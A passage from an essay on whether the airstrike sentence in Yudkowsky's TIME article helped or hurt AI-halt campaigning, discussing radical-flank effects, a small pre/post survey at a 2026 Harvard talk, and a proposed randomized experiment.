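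The sentence could also have helped. Campaigners sometimes argue that a radical wing makes moderates look reasonable, and a six-month pause does seem mild beside an airstrike. But the public can also decide that moderates and radicals are the same, as Haldar encouraged his audience to do. The two effects may have occurred in different audiences and partly canceled out.

A before-and-after survey comes closer to measuring persuasion. Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend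 a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do suggest that hearing the argument for an hour can raise newcomers' estimates of the risk. But the survey included no question about force, and people could become more afraid of AI without becoming more willing to support military action.

A simple experiment would give a much better idea of how the airstrike sentence affected readers. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either Yudkowsky's TIME article as published or a version without the airstrike sentence and the paragraph on nuclear war, then ask both groups how they feel about a halt and the people who propose one. A third group could read a version in which warnings and sanctions come before the strike. Nobody appears to have tried this, although it would cost very little and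 halt groups have argued over the sentence's effect for more than three years.
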